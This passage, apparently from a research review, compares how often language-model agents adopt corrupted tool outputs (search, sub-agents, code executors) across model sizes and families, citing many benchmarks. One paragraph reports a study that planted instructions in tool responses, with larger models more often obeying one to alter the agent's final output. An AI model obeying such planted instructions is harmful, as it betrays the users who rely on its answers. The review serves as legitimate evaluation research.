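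Arithmetic is a clearer case of over-reliance, because new events can't change the correct answer. Models that solved 85% of the problems unaided still accepted about a third of the corrupted results. However, the prompt told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, so the models may have accepted some of these results out of obedience rather than trust.

The agents did reject some impossible results. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of results when the plausible corruption kept the sign and 14.7% when it reversed it. The exponentiation problems all had positive bases, so a negative result was impossible. On these problems, eight of the 14 models had adoption rates between 45% and 50%, about what an agent would score by accepting every positive result and rejecting every negative one. This suggests that many models checked whether a result was possible but not whether it was correct.

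The sub-agent's lower rates may reflect summaries that left the claim out rather than greater scepticism. When six of the models received accurate summaries, the true claim reached the final answer only 68.1% of the time, while the same six passed on the false claim 39.0% of the time.

### Larger and smaller models of the same family

The 14 models include six pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The table gives adoption rates under plausible corruption, with the smaller model first. *Thinking* refers to Qwen3's reasoning mode.

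| Pair | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 and 235 billion | 81.9 → 75.7 | 42.2 → 38.6 | 52.2 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3 with thinking, 30 and 235 billion | 63.1 → 57.7 | 32.5 → 35.5 | 39.4 → 19.2 |
| Gemma 4, 12 and 31 billion | 78.9 → 66.0 | 61.4 → 22.5 | 21.0 → 20.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano and mini | 83.4 → 72.0 | 40.5 → 23.9 | 60.4 → 48.8 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion | 81.4 → 77.2 | 54.9 → 28.6 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
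| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and 3.7 flash | 44.0 → 41.1 | 45.4 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 8.3 |

The larger model adopted wrong tool outputs less often in 16 of the 18 comparisons: all six for search, and five of six each for the sub-agent and the code executor. Adoption fell by an average of about 7 points for search, 15 for the sub-agent and 10 for the code executor. This pattern holds across several developers and is the opposite of the trend in the smaller Qwen2.5 models.

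Some pairs don't isolate model size. The sizes of the GPT-5.4 and Gemini models are undisclosed, and the two Gemini models also belong to different generations. Sizes are known for the other four pairs, two of which compare the same Qwen3 sizes, once with thinking and once without.

One of the two exceptions, the Qwen3 thinking pair with the sub-agent, may be noise. The sub-agent test used only 45 documents, and even the average over all 14 models has a 95% interval from 31.9% to 48.5%. The other exception, GPT-OSS with the code executor, is also small, but it appeared again on GSM-Hard, a set of mathematical word problems with large numbers, where adoption rose with model size from 31.8% to 33.4%. In the main test, the larger GPT-OSS model adopted every corrupted logarithm, including those it had solved correctly on its own.

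Override rates also fell, but less consistently. They fell in five of six pairs for search, in all six for the sub-agent (though by only 0.1 points for Qwen3 without thinking), and in four for the code executor, where Gemma's stayed at 14.9%. The exception in search was again Qwen3 with thinking, whose override rate rose from 38.5% to 44.1%. The override rates for a small and a large model cover different sets of questions, so comparing them may understate the improvement.

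The advantage of size also depends on the kind of false answer. In search, the larger models adopted fewer misplaced answers in all six pairs, but they adopted more invented ones in three (both Qwen3 pairs and Gemini). In the Qwen3 thinking pair, the override rate for invented answers was 15.3% for the smaller model and 30.2% for the larger. An unfamiliar name may look like news from after the model's training, which would make it harder to reject than the name of a former chancellor who the model knows has left office. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

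### Do larger models resist more, or just know more?

Adoption can fall with size because a larger model can more often answer from memory. The results by type of question fit this explanation. From the smaller to the larger model of a pair, search adoption fell by about 10 points on average for facts that never change and 11 points for slowly changing ones, but only 3 points for fast-changing ones. A larger model has probably memorised more stable facts, but its size doesn't give it more recent information.

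A rough calculation separates the two effects. On its own, the smaller Qwen3 thinking model answered about 44% of the search questions correctly, and the larger one answered 57%. The smaller model adopted the false answer on 38.5% of the questions it knew, which implies a rate of about 83% on the others. If the larger model had kept both rates and only known more answers, its overall adoption rate would have been about 57%. Its actual rate was 57.7%, so greater knowledge alone could account for the whole decline.

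For Gemma, the same calculation predicts that adoption would fall by less than 2 points, but it fell by 13. The larger Gemma model must therefore also have been more likely to keep its own correct answers, or to reject false answers to questions it couldn't answer on its own. The other four pairs fall in between, and the larger model's greater knowledge explains less than half of the decline in each. The calculation assumes that agents see the false answer equally often on questions they can and can't answer on their own, so these proportions are rough.

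How often models adopted false results varied more by developer than by size. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite answered 67.0% of the search questions correctly and GPT-5.4 mini 67.8%, but false results overrode Gemini's right answers 30.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini's 66.0%. In arithmetic, Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, adopted 4.9% of corrupted results, while GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, adopted 58.0%, although both solved about nine in ten problems unaided. Something in how developers train their models seems to matter more than a severalfold difference in size.

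### Questions that take several steps

Yang and colleagues also tried tasks closer to practical use, including 60 questions from MuSiQue that require combining two to four facts. Here GPT-OSS got worse with size. Adoption rose from 63.8% at 20 billion parameters to 72.9% at 120 billion, and the override rate rose from 50.0% to 65.8%.

This is the most direct counterexample to the general decline, because the two models come from the same family and the larger one was much better at the task. Without a tool, the larger model answered 65.0% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 33.3%. But each model had only one run per question, and the gap in adoption is only about one standard error if the runs are treated as independent. The override rates are based on even fewer cases, at most 20 questions for the smaller model and 39 for the larger. The result shows that a larger model is not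 necessarily more resistant, but it is too weak to establish that multi-step questions reverse the trend.

On another task, model size made little difference because the agents nearly always accepted the tool's output. Seven models answered 60 multiple-choice questions about long texts from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension data set, using a sub-agent's reading report. The researchers changed one decisive sentence in each report. Adoption ranged from 91.1% to 97.7%, and the average override rate was 91.9%.

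That override rate overstates the fault. The questions had four options and the models were right only 40.3% of the time without a report, so some of their right answers were probably guesses. An agent guessing at random would answer a question correctly in at least two of three tries about 16% of the time, and the test would count it as knowing the answer. An agent that had only guessed and could not read the text had good reason to believe a report that appeared to come from a reader of the text.

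### Frontier models

To see whether the most capable models did better, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 a subset of 90 search questions. Each model answered once without tools and once with tool results altered to support a plausible false answer. The table gives percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Received the false answer | Override | Adoption |
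|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 36.5 (23.5–50.0) | 52.0 (41.1–62.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 33.3 (13.6–54.5) | 59.3 (46.4–71.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 40.0 (25.6–54.3) | 49.2 (37.7–61.5) |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 34.9 (23.8–46.8) | 48.9 (38.9–58.9) |

All four models adopted the false answer about half of the time when they saw it. They also adopted it on at least a third of the questions they had just answered correctly, with Sonnet 5 the lowest at exactly a third. These rates are lower than the main evaluation's averages of 68.0% and 56.4%, respectively. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the adoption rate falls from 83.4% for nano to 72.0% for mini and 52.0% for GPT-5.4, although the two smaller models answered the full set of questions. The intervals are too wide to rank the four models.

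Gemini 3.7 flash, from the main evaluation, was more resistant than any of the four frontier models. It adopted 41.1% of plausible false answers, and its override rate of 21.3% was lower than any of theirs. The comparison is loose because the question sets differ.

Adoption rates also don't account for the false answers a model avoids by not calling the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate but received the false answer on only 60% of the questions. Over all 90 questions, it gave the false answer about 36% of the time, the same as Opus 4.8. Grok 4.6 received the false answer every time and repeated it on 49% of the questions.

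Agents deferred far more when they had to work out the right answer rather than remember it. *DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 research tasks in which no document states the right answer, but two separate chains of records lead to it. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The experimenters leave all the records in place and add one ordinary-looking document, here a short trade review, that names the wrong supplier.

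In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer on 80.4% of the tasks it had solved before the false document was added, compared with an override rate of 36.5% in Yang and colleagues' search test. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 98.1% and 49.5%. The rates were higher in *DRNOISE* even though the agents could still find the correct answer. To do so, they had to keep searching after finding a ready-made answer and piece together a rival one, and many stopped early. Hu and Ramachandran's small models had similarly followed a lone outdated note.

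Skill at the task did not predict deference in *DRNOISE* either. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved the most tasks without the false document (96.3%) and deferred least among the strong models (72.6%), but DeepSeek V4 Flash solved more tasks than GPT-5.4 and also deferred more. Qwen3-32B had the lowest deference rate, 61.3%, but it solved only 13% of the tasks, so that rate is based on about 13 tasks per run.

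Developers have since released stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.4. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models in cybersecurity. There is little evidence on how this generation treats wrong tool outputs. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark for agents in businesses, includes one question that involves conflicting amounts. Claude Fable 5.1 answered it correctly in all six of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in one of six, and the other models in none of their 24 runs combined. The result is encouraging for Claude Fable 5.1, but it covers only one question, and the benchmark did not corrupt any tool.

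Developers' own tests can be hard to interpret. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in Fortune (2026), found that GPT-6 Astra's system card (the technical report released with the model) gives barely any detail about its hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. A low hallucination rate on such a test would not show whether a model resists false tool outputs. The figures of 49% to 59% therefore describe the frontier models of mid-2026 and may be too high or too low for later models.

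### Other comparisons of weaker and stronger models

Results were similar when mathematical tools failed only once, rather than permanently as in Yang and colleagues' study. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) corrupted at most one tool result per problem, for example by dropping one of the two solutions of a quadratic equation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved every graded problem when the tools worked, but with the corruption, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%.

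Sonnet, the stronger model, did better than Haiku, as the stronger model did in most of the family pairs. But the test had only 31 problems, the intervals overlap widely (55% to 86% for Haiku, 67% to 96% for Sonnet), and the models come from different generations. Both models' failures are more informative than the difference between them, because the problems were easy enough to solve mentally and a second call would have returned the right value.

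*The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between previous-generation web-browsing agents but provides little evidence about the effect of size. The study gave ten models 1,500 queries and measured how often they adopted false information that they had retrieved. The rate ranged from 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 67.7% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The closest comparison within a family is between two Gemini 2.5 models, Flash at 36.1% and the more capable Pro at 34.9%. The difference is in the expected direction but very small. The three-page paper does not explain how the researchers produced or identified the false information, so its rates are not comparable with adoption rates in other studies.

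Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, compared three model families at two sizes each: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and InternLM2.5 with 7 and 20 billion. In one test, they inserted a faulty tool call into an agent's record of its own work and measured whether the agent recovered. How much size helped depended on the fault. They did not feed the agents false facts.

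When the call used a wrong parameter name, the share of tasks completed fell by 15.4 points for the smaller Llama model and 6.5 for the larger. When the call had the right form but a wrong value, such as the wrong city in a weather query, the losses were 13.0 and 10.6 points. For Qwen2.5, a wrong value lowered completion by 13.6 points in the smaller model and 13.0 in one ten times larger. Xiong and colleagues think this is because reasoning improves less with size than the ability to follow a required format. Another possible reason is that a misnamed parameter usually produces an error message, while a wrong value can produce a normal-looking answer to the wrong question. If so, size helps agents recover from visible errors much more than from wrong outputs that look normal.

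Another of their tests planted instructions in tool responses. Larger models were less likely to obey an instruction to abandon the user's task, but more likely to obey one to alter the agent's final output. Obedience to the second kind rose with size in all three families, from 28.3% to 37.0% for Qwen2.5, from 9.7% to 16.2% for Llama and from 7.2% to 9.5% for InternLM. Xiong and colleagues suggest that such requests resemble ordinary user instructions, which larger models follow more faithfully. This does not contradict the falling adoption rates, because obeying an instruction differs from believing a claim, but it shows that a skill that grows with size can make a model easier to mislead through its tools.

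### Why deference can rise in small models and fall in large ones

Wang and Vemuri's rising trend and Yang and colleagues' falling one come from different size ranges, and a simple calculation shows how they could belong to a single curve. Suppose that an agent keeps its own answer with probability *k*, and that otherwise it manages to use the tool and copy its output correctly with probability *u*. Its adoption rate is then

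adoption = *u*(1 − *k*).

Three agents with made-up values show how adoption can rise and then fall with scale, even though resistance never declines. A very small model that often fails to call the tool or garbles the result might have *u* = 0.6 and *k* = 0, and so adopt 60% of outputs. A somewhat larger model that uses the tool reliably but almost never keeps its own answer, with *u* = 0.98 and *k* = 0.01, adopts 97%. A much larger one, with *u* = 1 and *k* = 0.3, adopts 70%. Adoption rises at first because the model gets better at using tools, then falls because it more often has a good answer of its own to keep.

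The known facts about the two experiments fit this account. Wang and Vemuri's smallest models either rarely called the tool or gained nothing by departing from its outputs, and none of their models could classify papers as well as the tool on average. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, the models could solve most problems without the executor, so they had more accuracy to lose by deferring to it and better reason to reject its outputs.

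The two experiments also used different measures. Wang and Vemuri measured how often the agent agreed with a tool that was often right, across all papers, including those for which the agent never called the tool. In the search and sub-agent tests, Yang and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent had received the false content, which excludes some of the failures that lowered agreement in the smallest Qwen2.5 models. Their corrupted outputs were always wrong, so a larger model that recognised more errors would adopt fewer of these outputs. With a tool that is often right, the same model might also accept more of the tool's good corrections, so its agreement rate could stay high or rise.

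Adoption of wrong tool outputs may follow a single curve, rising and then falling as models get larger, but this is still only a conjecture because the two experiments differ in their tools, prompts and model families as well as in model size. Researchers could test it directly with the Qwen3 family, whose models range from 0.6 billion parameters, the smallest size Hu and Ramachandran used, to 235 billion, the largest Yang and colleagues used. If the conjecture is right, adoption of the same corrupted outputs should peak somewhere between those sizes, and the peak should come at a smaller size on tasks that smaller models can already do without tools.

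## Do larger models tell right tool outputs from wrong ones?

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the larger model of a family usually adopted fewer wrong tool outputs than the smaller one. It may have judged the tools better, or it may have trusted them less. A test with only wrong outputs cannot distinguish these explanations, so *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models both right and wrong retrieved documents.

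When their own answer was wrong, the models followed a right document at similar rates, from 79% to 90%. The rate at which they followed a wrong document when their own answer was right varied more, from 31% to 63%. The measure *D* = *H* − *F* from the first section was 0.59 for Claude Opus, 0.48 for Claude Sonnet, 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for GPT-3.5. Of each company's two models, the stronger one was better at telling right documents from wrong ones. But GPT-4o, which then led a popular ranking of chat models, had about half the *D* of Claude Opus.

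### Four combinations of right and wrong

In August 2026, Varlamov and colleagues published the same kind of test for tools, with 542 factual questions that each have a checked answer and a plausible false one. One question asks who played Colonel Potter in the television series M\*A\*S\*H. The right answer is Harry Morgan, and the false one is McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer. The researchers first had each model answer from memory, then asked it again with a tool output in the prompt. A model that had correctly named Harry Morgan switched to McLean Stevenson when the tool output gave that name.

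The model and the tool can both be right or both be wrong, or only one of them can be right. If both are wrong, the best response is to point out the disagreement and decline to answer. As a separate control, the researchers showed the models an error message instead of a tool output.

The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and it gave too few usable answers with two of the three prompt wordings. The table shows percentages averaged over the three wordings for the other four models and for a much larger one that they added as a probe.

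| Model | Keeps its right answer against a wrong tool | Follows a right tool | Repeats the tool when both are wrong | Abstains after a tool error | Approximate *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 84.4 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 99.5 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 80.6 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 73.9 | −0.03 |
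| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 21 | 96 | 85 | 44 | 0.17 |

The four smaller models nearly always followed the tool, whether or not it was right. Three of them had a *D* slightly below zero, so they gave up right answers about as readily as they accepted right corrections.

These values of *D* are approximate because they use the rate of following a right tool as *H* and 100% minus retention as *F*. This *F* also counts abstentions and third answers, so it is too high and makes *D* too low. According to their appendix, Varlamov and colleagues pooled the rate of following a right tool over all questions with a right output. If these include questions on which the tool merely confirmed the model's answer, *H* and *D* are too high.

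Two people read 120 model responses to wrong tool outputs and found none that mentioned a disagreement between the tool and the model's own knowledge.

None of the four instruction-tuned models kept its right answer significantly more often when the false answer was more obviously wrong. The researchers tested this on 443 of the questions with a second false answer that was much further from the truth, such as a person from another country or one born at least 150 years earlier or later. When their own answer was also wrong, however, all four models repeated these distant answers less often than the close ones, so they evidently detected a difference between the two.

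### What one 70-billion-parameter model adds

The larger Llama model kept more of its right answers than any of the smaller models and also followed right tools most often. Its approximate *D* is 0.17, against 0.10 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. This is an improvement in judgement, since a model that only deferred less would have followed right tools less often. But the larger model still gave up a right answer in about four of five conflicts with a wrong tool.

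As with override rates, the averages probably understate the gain because they cover different questions for each model. The larger model alone was right from memory on 401 items, and the smaller model alone on 48. On the 185 items that both knew, the larger model's retention was 13.3 points higher (95% interval 7.6 to 19.6), compared with about 4 points higher in the overall averages. Its rate of following right tools was 2.9 points higher on shared questions. Together, these differences suggest that *D* rose by about 0.16 on comparable questions, rather than 0.07.

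However, the larger model was no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones when it did not know the answer itself. When its own answer was wrong, the 8-billion-parameter Llama followed a right tool 93.1% of the time and repeated a wrong one 78.6% of the time, a difference of 14.5 points. For the larger model, the difference was about 11 points. The larger model's higher *D* comes from the questions it could answer itself.

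The larger model also abstained after only 44% of tool errors. Varlamov and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but a model that can answer correctly without the tool can reasonably do so when the tool fails. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did something similar. In cases where it had a correct answer of its own, it gave that answer 35% of the time when the error was a denied permission, compared with 9% when the error was an unavailable service. The 70-billion-parameter model could answer more questions correctly on its own, so some of its replies after a tool error may have been correct.

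The two Llama models differ in more than size. The larger one is from a later generation (3.3 rather than 3.1), and the researchers ran a quantised version of it, which stores its weights at lower precision to save memory. They ran it with a single random seed and present the result as a description of one model, not as a trend.

The benchmark's history is another reason for caution. An earlier version put the same model's retention at 84%, not 21%. Between the two versions, the researchers replaced false answers, rebuilt the set from individual questions and corrected other faults. In one revision, they replaced 271 of 276 false answers with new ones that two people had screened for plausibility, and all five smaller models then repeated wrong outputs 15 to 22 points more often. The 21% retention rate therefore depends as much on how believable the false answers were as on the model.

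### A change of wording can matter more than size

Varlamov and colleagues tested three wordings of their instructions with the same questions and tool outputs. Each model's retention varied by 7 to 15 points across the wordings, about as much as the models differed from one another. Qwen had the highest retention of the four models with one wording and the lowest with another.

The wording of the instructions affects discernment just as much. With the reference wording, the 8-billion-parameter Llama kept 9.3% of its right answers and followed 87.8% of right tool outputs, for a *D* of about −0.03. Its average over all three wordings is 0.10, so it must have averaged about 0.17 with the other two, the same as the 70-billion-parameter model's average over all three. Rephrasing the instructions changed the smaller model's *D* by about 0.20, which is more than the difference between the two models,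 whether measured on all questions or on shared ones.

The standard prompt included a sentence saying that the tool could not be called again and that the model should answer now. When the researchers removed this sentence, the smaller Llama's retention hardly changed, but it followed right tool outputs 9.3 points less often. A model's rate of deference can therefore depend on wording that gives no information about the tool's reliability, so a comparison between two sizes should use several wordings.

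### Four sizes of the same family

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on size, although its models read retrieved evidence rather than calling tools. A model first judges a claim without evidence. It then judges the claim again, with accurate evidence if it was wrong or altered evidence if it was right. The *margin* is the share of wrong verdicts the model corrects plus the share of right verdicts it keeps, minus 1. Because a claim can only be supported or refuted, giving up a right verdict means accepting the altered evidence, so the margin equals *D* without the approximations needed above.

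In the Llama 3 family, the margin rose with size across models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, from negative values for the two smallest to 0.50 for the largest. The largest model corrected many more of its wrong verdicts than the 8-billion-parameter model did, and it also kept more of its right ones. This is the clearest evidence so far that discernment improves with size.

The rise is less certain in the middle of the range. Sun and colleagues name only the two smallest models as having negative margins in this comparison, but their main results also show a clearly negative margin for Llama 3 8B. Most of the improvement may therefore occur between 8 and 70 billion parameters, where there are no measurements.

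Across model families, knowing more did not ensure better judgement. Without evidence, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters judged 87.7% of the claims correctly and DeepSeek-V3 64.2%. After both were given altered evidence for the claims they had right, each ended at about 45%. This counts against using a model's initial accuracy to gauge its discernment, but not against a benefit from size, since DeepSeek-V3 is many times larger than Qwen3.

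In other tests of misleading text, larger models did better in some ways and worse in others. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), which compares models from two families, reports that a model with 13 billion parameters resisted false statements about four times as well as one with 111 million, but that larger models were more likely to copy irrelevant words from the prompt. *When Context Misleads* (2026) finds that larger Qwen3 base models learned more from examples in the prompt and resisted misleading ones less. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a far more capable model, scored only 13.6% on the same test. An example in a prompt is closer to an instruction than to a claim of fact, so a model may have better reason to follow it than to follow a false search result.

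### When following the tool always counts as right

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures the opposite failure, in which a model calls a tool and then ignores the result. The test has 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property that require a tool. In each, the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would plausibly remember, and only the tool's value counts as correct. Another 250 tasks offer the same tools but don't require them.

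| Model | Ignored the result, % of tasks needing a tool | Ignored the result, % of those on which it called one | Called a tool when none was needed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.4 | 38 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.2 | 15 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 5.1 | 7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 2.0 | 2 | 0.0 |

Soni reports ignored results as a share of all 750 tasks, including those on which the model skipped the tool. The middle column excludes those on which it skipped the tool. By either measure, the larger model in each family used the tool's value more often.

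Ignoring fewer tool results is an improvement in Soni's test, but the same behaviour would count as over-reliance if the tool were wrong. Soni's tasks present the model with much the same situation as Varlamov and colleagues' questions with a wrong tool, since in both an output contradicts something the model seems to remember. They differ only in which value the experimenters made correct. A model that copied every tool output would never be marked down for ignoring a result in Soni's test, but it would keep none of its right answers in Varlamov and colleagues' test. The fall in ignored results is therefore evidence about *H*, but Soni's test does not measure *F*.

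Some of the ignored results also had little to do with trust. The rule-based part of the scoring marks a result as ignored if the expected value is missing from the answer, and two language models then check for paraphrases. An answer that lost the value through poor formatting could look the same as one in which the model rejected it. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters ignored 38% of results here but followed 93% of right outputs in Varlamov and colleagues' test, where it only had to repeat a short answer. The larger Llama model may have improved mainly at including the tool's value in a longer, structured reply.

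The differences between subjects do not suggest careful judgement either. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate of ignored results under rule-based scoring was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. A model should have particularly little confidence in its memory on the finance tasks, because they involve figures that change constantly, such as share prices and company values. The models therefore did not defer most where deferring made most sense, though Soni warns that the rates may partly reflect how the tasks were built.

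The more capable model did not always ignore fewer results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored 4.4%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored 2.8%. Soni's test counts every ignored result as a mistake, so it cannot show whether Sonnet had better reasons to doubt those values.

Training, and not only size, strongly affects how often models make unnecessary tool calls. On tasks that needed no tool, Llama 3.1 70B called one 77.7% of the time, while Qwen2.5 72B never did. The larger Llama did better than the smaller one but far worse than a Qwen model with a tenth of its parameters. Unnecessary calls do not measure deference, but these results suggest that size alone does not explain good tool use.

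Models can get mathematics problems wrong by ignoring correct tool outputs. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models trained to write and run code while they reason. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to a curve. Its program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model trusted its own reasoning and answered 18. Such errors made up at least 15% of wrong answers in every combination of the four models and four problem sets tested.

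Unlike the models that copied false facts, these models erred by trusting the tool too little. In the problems they got wrong, they sided with their reasoning more than half the time when it contradicted the tool. These figures are shares of errors, so they do not show how often the models rightly overruled the tool.

### Why conflicts are rarer in larger models

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, measured how often models' answers from tools differ from their answers from memory. They had seven models answer questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, once from memory alone and once with tools alone, and recorded a conflict when the two answers to a question differed.

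The largest models' own answers conflicted with tool outputs much less often. The conflict rate was 14% to 27% in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and the 70- and 72-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, compared with 49% and 83% in two 8-billion-parameter models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that larger models have richer internal knowledge, which brings their answers closer to those of the tools.

However, the answer "from the tool" also depends on the model, which has to choose the tool, give it the right input and read the output. A mistake at any of these steps can create a conflict even if the tool works perfectly. Adding up Cheng and colleagues' categories shows how much this matters. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column covers only questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right.

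| Model | Conflict | Right from memory | Right with tools | Tool answer is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 76.9 | 81.4 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 15.5 | 75.2 | 81.3 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 26.9 | 73.9 | 70.6 | 42 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 75.4 | 54.5 | 26.7 | 14 |
| Watt, 8 billion | 48.6 | 53.2 | 39.1 | 20 |
| Groq-Llama 3, 8 billion | 83.2 | 48.8 | 11.9 | 3 |

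Groq-Llama answered 49% of the questions correctly from memory but only 12% with tools. A model that used a calculator or search engine competently should not do that much worse with one, so most of Groq-Llama's conflicts probably came from failed tool use. The larger models knew more and used the tools better, and the conflict rate cannot separate these two advantages.

QwQ is an exception to the pattern because it has more parameters than Watt but many more conflicts. Its poor results here are probably weak evidence of its general ability with tools, because in Soni's test it used tools correctly on 79% of the tasks that needed one, about as often as Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters.

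Cheng and colleagues also tried to measure which source models follow when their memory and a tool conflict. They define *tool bias* as the chance that a model follows a wrong tool answer when its memory was right, and *memory bias* as the chance that it follows a wrong memory when the tool was right. For Llama 3.3, they report a tool bias of 44.3% and a memory bias of 40.2%, which would suggest a slight tendency to follow tools. The three models with the most conflicts have a tool bias of at most 0.2%, which would mean that they almost never follow a wrong tool answer over a correct memory.

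But the reported figures do not fit these definitions. For every model, the two biases add up to within 0.2 points of the share of questions without a conflict. Llama's add up to 84.5%, exactly its no-conflict rate, and Watt's 0.0% and 51.4% add up to its own. Rates measured only on conflicts would have no reason to match that share. The figures seem to divide up cases in which the model had no conflict to resolve, so they are not evidence that larger models trust tools more.

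The last column of the table shows that when exactly one answer was right, it was the tool's in 75% of cases for Llama 3.3 and in 3% for Groq-Llama. Without other evidence, the larger model should have followed the tool's answer and the smaller one its memory. In the first section's example, the stronger agent had more reason to keep its own answer, but that example held the tool's accuracy fixed. A stronger agent that also gets better answers from its tools can be right to defer to them more.

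## Do stronger agents lose less when a tool is wrong?

A stronger agent may reject more wrong tool outputs than a weaker one and still lose more correct answers to them, because it had more to begin with. Neither the adoption rate nor *D* measures that loss. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured it by comparing the same agents' performance with faithful searches, misleading searches and no evidence (their fallback).

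### What misleading searches cost

Most of the experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. In the main misleading condition, every search returned paragraphs from the wrong pages. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Faithful searches | No information | Misleading searches | Points of fallback lost | Share of fallback lost |
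|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 17.6 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 49.9 | 95% |

All four models scored lower with misleading searches than with no information. GPT-4o lost by far the most points because it had the highest score without information. It ended up below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had scored less than half as high as GPT-4o without information. The percentage of its no-information score that each model lost shows no clear trend with model strength.

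The same figures give a rough break-even point for each agent. Suppose that searches are misleading throughout on a proportion *p* of questions and faithful on the rest. If *C*, *N* and *M* are the scores with faithful searches, no information and misleading searches, the agent is better off with the tool only while

*p* < (*C* − *N*) / (*C* − *M*).

The limit is 73% for the smaller Qwen model, 56% for the larger one and 93% for Llama, but only 21% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gained less from good searches and lost more to bad ones, so searching was worthwhile only with a much more reliable tool.

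GPT-4o's steep drop with misleading searches came partly from failing to give up on a useless tool, not only from believing false claims. It used 7.81 of its eight permitted steps on average, so it was often still searching near the limit. When searches returned nothing, it evidently answered from memory much more often. Results on FEVER, a test of judging whether claims are true, also suggest a cause besides false belief. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.1% with no information to 11.0% with misleading evidence, and Llama fell from 42.5% to 3.1%. Choosing at random among FEVER's three labels would have scored about 33%. The agents may have run out of steps or reported that the evidence was insufficient, which would be a sensible response to irrelevant paragraphs.

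Two further tests of Qwen2.5-7B used errors that were easier to believe. When searches returned pages on related topics that did not support the right answer, the model scored 9.5 on HotpotQA, still well below its fallback of 22.3. In a pilot with 100 school mathematics problems, it solved 83% with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator gave no information and 14% when the calculator gave wrong results. In the last case, whole-number results were off by about 10%, and repeating a calculation returned the same wrong value. The calculator test is closer to ordinary deference because a calculator always returns a definite answer, but a pilot with one model cannot show whether stronger agents lose less.

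The main experiment also has little evidence about model strength. GPT-4o was the only proprietary model, and it answered only 100 HotpotQA questions. The version tested was from August 2024, which is old by late 2026. Zhang and colleagues say this is not enough to establish a trend across frontier systems.

### How many right answers do larger models lose?

The search test by Yang and colleagues allows a comparison within model families. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly without the tool and has an override rate of *V*, the share of all questions on which it gives up a right answer for the false one is about

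lost answers = *aV*.

This product rises with model size whenever *a* grows by a larger factor than *V* shrinks. Yang and colleagues do not report the product, so the figures below are estimates based on their averages for plausible corruption. They are percentages of all questions, with the smaller model first.

| Pair | Right answers lost, search | Right answers left, search | Right answers lost, code executor |
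|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 and 235 billion | 32 → 36 | 10 → 18 | 34 → 23 |
| Qwen3 with thinking, 30 and 235 billion | 17 → 25 | 27 → 32 | 32 → 15 |
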